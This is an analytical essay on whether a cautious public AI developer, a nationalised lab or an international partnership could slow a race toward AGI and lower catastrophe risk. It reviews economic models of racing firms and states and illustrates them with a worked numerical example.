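A public developer that wants to lower prices has to keep up with the frontier, but some researchers think one could instead deliberately move more slowly and put more of its effort into safety. They are mostly thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. If several developers race to build it, each may cut corners on safety, and a careless winner could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Whether a public project would reduce that risk depends on how private developers would react to a careful public rival, and on whether a government would stay careful once it owned a developer.

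### More firms and more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance of disaster but delays arrival. Extra competitors usually help customers by lowering prices, but in this model they make AGI more likely to be disastrous when it comes, because more of the industry's fixed pool of resources goes to speed.

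There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race in the first case because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving each firm more chips or money always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few firms, the extra resources can fund safety work as well as faster development, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them. South Korea, Britain and the EU are doing nearly the opposite by helping new developers enter, though these developers are so far behind the frontier that they hardly affect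 this race.

The paper claims only that cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments", as can mergers, controls on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves. According to the Harris School's more encouraging account, a government project that put safety first could also lead private competitors to behave more cautiously, and Switzerland "is now advancing a similar model".

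The account doesn't name the Swiss project. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* is a reprint of the same article, so it adds no evidence. If the remark refers to Apertus, the comparison is poor, because frontier companies have no reason to slow down for a model that doesn't compete with theirs.

### Adding a careful developer or replacing a fast one

The effect of a public project depends heavily on whether it joins the private firms or replaces one of them. An invented example, much simpler than the paper's model, illustrates this. Each developer chooses a speed, s. Its chance of winning the race is its speed divided by everyone's combined speed, S. If it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability s, because going faster means testing less. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe gives every developer a payoff of −1.

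A firm's expected payoff, U, is its chance of a safe win minus the total risk of catastrophe:

U = (s − 2s² − the sum of its rivals' squared speeds)/S

If the firm goes slightly faster, the top of this fraction grows at the rate 1 − 4s and the bottom at the rate 1. The fraction stops growing when 1 − 4s equals U, so the firm's best speed is

s = (1 − U)/4

The less a firm expects to get out of the race, the faster it goes.

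With two private firms, each has an even chance of winning and, if it wins, an 80 percent chance that the win is safe. Its payoff is therefore 0.40 minus the 20 percent risk, or 0.20, which makes 0.20 its best speed. The table shows the results for other mixes of developers, with the public developer's speed fixed.

| Developers | Speed of each private firm | Chance that the public developer wins | Risk of catastrophe |
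|---|---|---|---|
| Two private | 0.20 | – | 20.0% |
| Two private, one public at 0.05 | 0.21 | 11% | 19.3% |
| Two private, one public at 0.10 | 0.22 | 19% | 19.8% |
| Two private, one public at 0.15 | 0.23 | 25% | 21.0% |
| Three private | 0.25 | – | 25.0% |
| One private, one public at 0.10 | 0.155 | 39% | 13.3% |

If the two private firms had kept their speed at 0.20, a public entrant at 0.10 would have cut the risk to 18 percent, because it would sometimes win and its wins are safer. But the entrant also lowers the private firms' chance of winning. Their payoffs fall from 0.20 to 0.12 each, they speed up to 0.22, and nearly all the reduction in risk disappears.

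In this example, an entrant reduces risk only if its speed is below about 0.11, half that of its private rivals. At 0.15, it increases risk even though it is still clearly the most careful developer in the race. Even at the best speed, about 0.05, it lowers risk by less than one percentage point.

Replacement works much better because the remaining private firm's reaction now helps. The firm faces a slower rival, so its chance of winning rises from 50 to 61 percent and its payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.38. Because it has more to lose from a catastrophe and less need to hurry, it slows to 0.155, and the risk falls by a third.

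The example also reproduces Dziuda's point that firms may race even when they expect to gain nothing. Each firm expects a payoff of exactly zero when there are three private firms, and a loss of 0.09 when there are four. A firm in the four-firm race still stays in, because if it dropped out alone, the other three would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 25 percent, and its expected loss would rise to 0.25.

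### How an entrant could calm its rivals

One reason the Harris School's claim can still be right is that the result depends on what would have happened without the public project. Two private firms and a public one at 0.10 carry almost the same risk as two private firms alone, but much less than three private firms. If the public project kept out a third company that was about to enter, the other two would go at 0.22 instead of 0.25, and the project would deserve credit for that reduction.

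Another reason is that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model has a fixed pool of resources, so a public project that takes chips and researchers from private firms leaves them less to race with. If it took enough to hold each of the two private firms to a speed of 0.15, the risk in the example would fall to about 14 percent, nearly as low as with replacement. A real project would have to be enormous to have this effect. The same crowding out is a drawback when the aim is cheap AI.

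Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, doesn't assume a fixed pool. Each laboratory keeps its own computing power when others enter, and the danger depends on how much of that power goes into making models more capable. Gan asks what happens when one laboratory commits to going slower. If all of them start out level and the commitment is small, rivals slow down too when

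Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when the ratio is smaller. Here Π is the prize for winning commercial leadership, B is what a laboratory is worth without the prize, and N is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down, as in the example above. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. A careful developer is therefore more likely to calm its rivals when there are few of them.

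Gan also calculates what would happen if one laboratory nearly stopped its capability research. The calculation assumes that three racing laboratories each use half their computing for capability research, and that together they have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the level of risk. If one laboratory nearly stops, the others cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a rule makes all three nearly stop, the risk falls to 6 percent, so one laboratory acting alone achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would.

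A government that can impose binding rules on every developer can slow the race without having a developer of its own. The American government hasn't tried this. In September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits, but not speed. Gan finds that it wouldn't slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from getting ahead.

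A public laboratory could also stay out of the race and publish safety research for everyone to use. In Gan's calculation, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the competing laboratories didn't change their speed. But they would use some of the extra safety to go faster, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent. Most of the benefit would remain, and the public laboratory wouldn't reduce any competitor's chance of winning. This seems a less risky choice than running a slow competitor, although it would prevent less harm than getting one laboratory to stop almost completely.

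### When companies would pause

Speeds in these models stay fixed for the whole race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profit grows at the rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at the rate β as its rival's improves. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end for both.

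What they do depends on λ, the rate at which disasters happen when they race, averaged in a particular way:

| Disaster rate | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race |
| λ between the two limits | They may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety is stable, and racing at all times is not |

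For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In the lowest range, a careful public developer can't make a company pause, because the company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the highest range, companies already have reason to slow down. A public developer is most useful in between, where both companies would be better off going slowly but neither wants to go slowly alone. If it is known to prefer the slow outcome, it could make that outcome easier to reach.

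It shouldn't promise to go slowly no matter what, though. Suppose that λ is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety, and that the discount rate is 3. The company's expected profits, as a multiple of its profit rate at the start, are then:

| What the two developers do | Company's expected profits |
|---|---|
| Both keep pace with safety | 0.400 |
| The company races and the public developer keeps pace | 0.417 |
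| Both race | 0.345 |

If the public developer always goes slowly, the company earns more by racing. It has a reason to hold back only if the public developer would start racing in response. In the simpler example with two developers, an unconditional promise to go slowly made the private firm less inclined to race. Going faster gave that firm only a better chance at a single prize and made its own win riskier. The company here earns more profit every day that it is ahead.

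Two other results are relevant to a public project. The first is that faster progress in safety research makes the slow outcome easier to sustain, which is more hopeful than Gan's finding that laboratories use some of that progress to go faster. The second is that secrecy makes the slow outcome harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow companies' internal work. A public laboratory could give evaluators this access itself, but secret progress at a company would still be a problem.

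The disaster rate also depends only on the most capable AI. A careful developer that trails the leaders, as every public developer now does, doesn't directly reduce that rate. The public project would have to catch up with the leaders before it could slow them by example.

### Releasing too early or too late

Competition can also affect when companies release their AI models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI now or test it first and release it later. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. Release also reveals whether the AI is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Because the firms use similar methods, each can also learn something about its own AI from the other's release.

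Choi and colleagues compare the outcome with what would maximize the firms' joint profits. When the AI is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, both firms may release too early for fear of losing customers. When it is more likely to be unsafe, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether it is safe, so too few release early. When the risk is higher still, both wait, as they would if they cooperated. A public developer that always waits would therefore be the wrong choice in the middle case, where the market lacks a developer willing to release first.

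A public release can also start a race. If a firm learns more from testing than from watching its rival, the rival's release makes it more eager to release too, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. A race is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike. A public model that many companies build on would make their technologies more alike, but one that uses a different method, as SPRIND's teams are trying to do, would not.

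The paper's remedies don't involve a public developer. A company's liability for harm should be in proportion to its share of the benefits, so a company that keeps a fifth of the benefits should pay for a fifth of the harm. Governments could also try to shrink the advantage of being first. Where neither is practical, they can regulate risky releases directly, as the EU's AI Act does. The analysis assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, but a public developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

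### A partnership that absorbs its rivals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership of the American government, its allies and companies to carry out the largest training runs. The partners would first agree on a pilot project, run it and gradually increase its funding. They would then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that this would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than leaving AGI to big companies or to one state.

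Under a companion agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This would give states a reason to cooperate and make it harder for new competitors to enter the AI race.

In the invented example, the benefits come late. A pilot at a speed of 0.10 alongside two private firms leaves the risk at 19.8 percent. The risk falls to 13.3 percent when the partnership absorbs one firm and to 10 percent when it absorbs both. If the project stops after the pilot, it will have added another developer while barely improving safety. If the government hurries and runs the pilot at 0.20, the private firms speed up to 0.24 and the risk rises to nearly 23 percent.

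Companies may no longer need to join such a partnership for funding. Belfield expected a leading training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. But Anthropic's commitments to buy computing show that a company can now plan spending on that scale. Governments would probably have to force the leading developers to join, or withhold chips from those that refused.

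A government strong enough to do that could instead set a speed limit and leave the companies independent, which would preserve price competition. The partnership has one advantage over a speed limit. If all the largest training runs take place at a few secure sites, inspectors have fewer places to watch, and a company can't secretly get ahead. But one design mistake would affect the whole project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which takes no position on whether to centralize, warns that a project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

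China would presumably be outside the partnership for years. A single foreign rival doesn't remove the benefit in the example, where one private firm and one careful public project carry a 13.3 percent risk. But that rival might not react as a company would. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that an American national project would alarm other countries, which could see it as an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. Including allies might reassure them, but it would do little to reassure China.

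### Taking over a failing laboratory

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a simpler way to replace private developers. They argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors decide they will never earn enough. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and public utilities would run the data centers. The new agencies would aim for useful AI instead of AGI, and would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public.

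Schneier and Sanders wrote this in August 2026, when several technology stocks were falling. Investors don't seem to have rejected Anthropic, at least, after its public offering in November.

Taking over a failing company reduces risk much less than the replacement in the example, because the company would have closed anyway. Suppose there are three private firms, with a risk of 25 percent, and one is about to close. If the government lets it close, two firms remain and the risk falls to 20 percent. If the government takes it over and runs it at 0.10, the risk is 19.8 percent, so the rescue, like public entry, has almost no effect. Taking over a healthy company and slowing it down would reduce the risk from 25 to 19.8 percent, but it would cost the government far more.

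The rescue would do more good if the failed company's researchers and chips would otherwise go to its rivals. But Schneier and Sanders's plan would make it hard to keep the researchers, because they want to pay staff on civil service terms and accept that those who object can leave. If Google hired the best of them, the public laboratory would be careful partly because it could no longer keep up.

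Schneier and Sanders also support nationalization for other reasons, such as lawful training data and freedom from advertisers. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories. This shows that governments can run such laboratories, but none of the three governments has taken over a frontier company or had to decide whether to hold back a model that was ahead of everyone else's.

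### Whether a state can promise caution

The example fixes the public developer's speed at 0.10, but a real government could change that speed at any time. Some influential advisers want a public project in order to go faster. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* records that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

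Military rivalry is the obvious source of pressure. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. A model from the research organization RAND suggests that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the milder point that governments may have to choose between safety measures and domestic AI progress, especially if they think other countries aren't taking similar measures.

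*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe doesn't restrain two rival countries. A catastrophe would harm a country equally whether it or its rival caused it, so the harm doesn't affect how the country compares winning with losing, and it is left with the fear of coming second.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is less gloomy. In its model, pausing is a country's best choice when the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds what the country expects to gain from the race. That threshold depends partly on how far apart the rivals are. The paper uses a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

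The disagreement is about whether a country's restraint makes the world safer. Restraint achieves nothing if a rival will build the same dangerous AI a month later. But it benefits even a selfish government if the country's own project is a large part of the danger, or if its pause leads the rival to slow down. A country with a comfortable lead is in the best position to hold back.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) quantifies that margin. In its simulation, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses capability work for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If both countries pause, it falls to 27 percent. If only the leader pauses, the follower overtakes it after 12 months, so a longer pause needs an agreement. These figures are much better than Gan's for one of three equal laboratories, because here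 the country that pauses is ahead.

Under "Plan B" in the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the American government would help to build a lead of at least a year over its rivals, then use up that lead on alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend. It would also sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, such as Chinese ones. China would have no reason to believe that the United States would stop racing once it was well ahead, and it might well react to the race and any attacks before then.

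Elections make caution harder to promise because the next government can reverse it. The only binding US federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, a 2023 executive order, required companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. A law would last longer, but the legislature that funds a laboratory each year could still tell it to hurry. Voters might also punish a government for an AI accident, which would encourage caution, but only after an accident had happened. A rival's better model makes the news the same day, so the pressure to hurry comes sooner.

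The South Korean ministry responded to the preview of Claude Mythos with more chips rather than more safety testing. This is some evidence of how a democracy reacts to a rival's progress, but weak evidence of what a leading country would do, because South Korea had no lead to protect.

A government could make its promise of caution more believable by giving others the power to check it. Outside evaluators could have access to the laboratory and the right to publish what they find. A law could reserve a fixed share of the laboratory's computing for safety research. A project run by allied countries could require several governments to consent to faster development, so an election in one country wouldn't be enough to change course. These measures would make breaking the promise slower or more embarrassing, but a government that believed it was about to lose a war would probably break it anyway.

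The Apertus project's caution is easy to believe, because the Swiss universities running it don't have enough chips to race the leading companies. The same shortage keeps the project from influencing those companies. A public project that could influence them would need similar computing power, and its rivals would then have to judge what the government would do with that power in a crisis.
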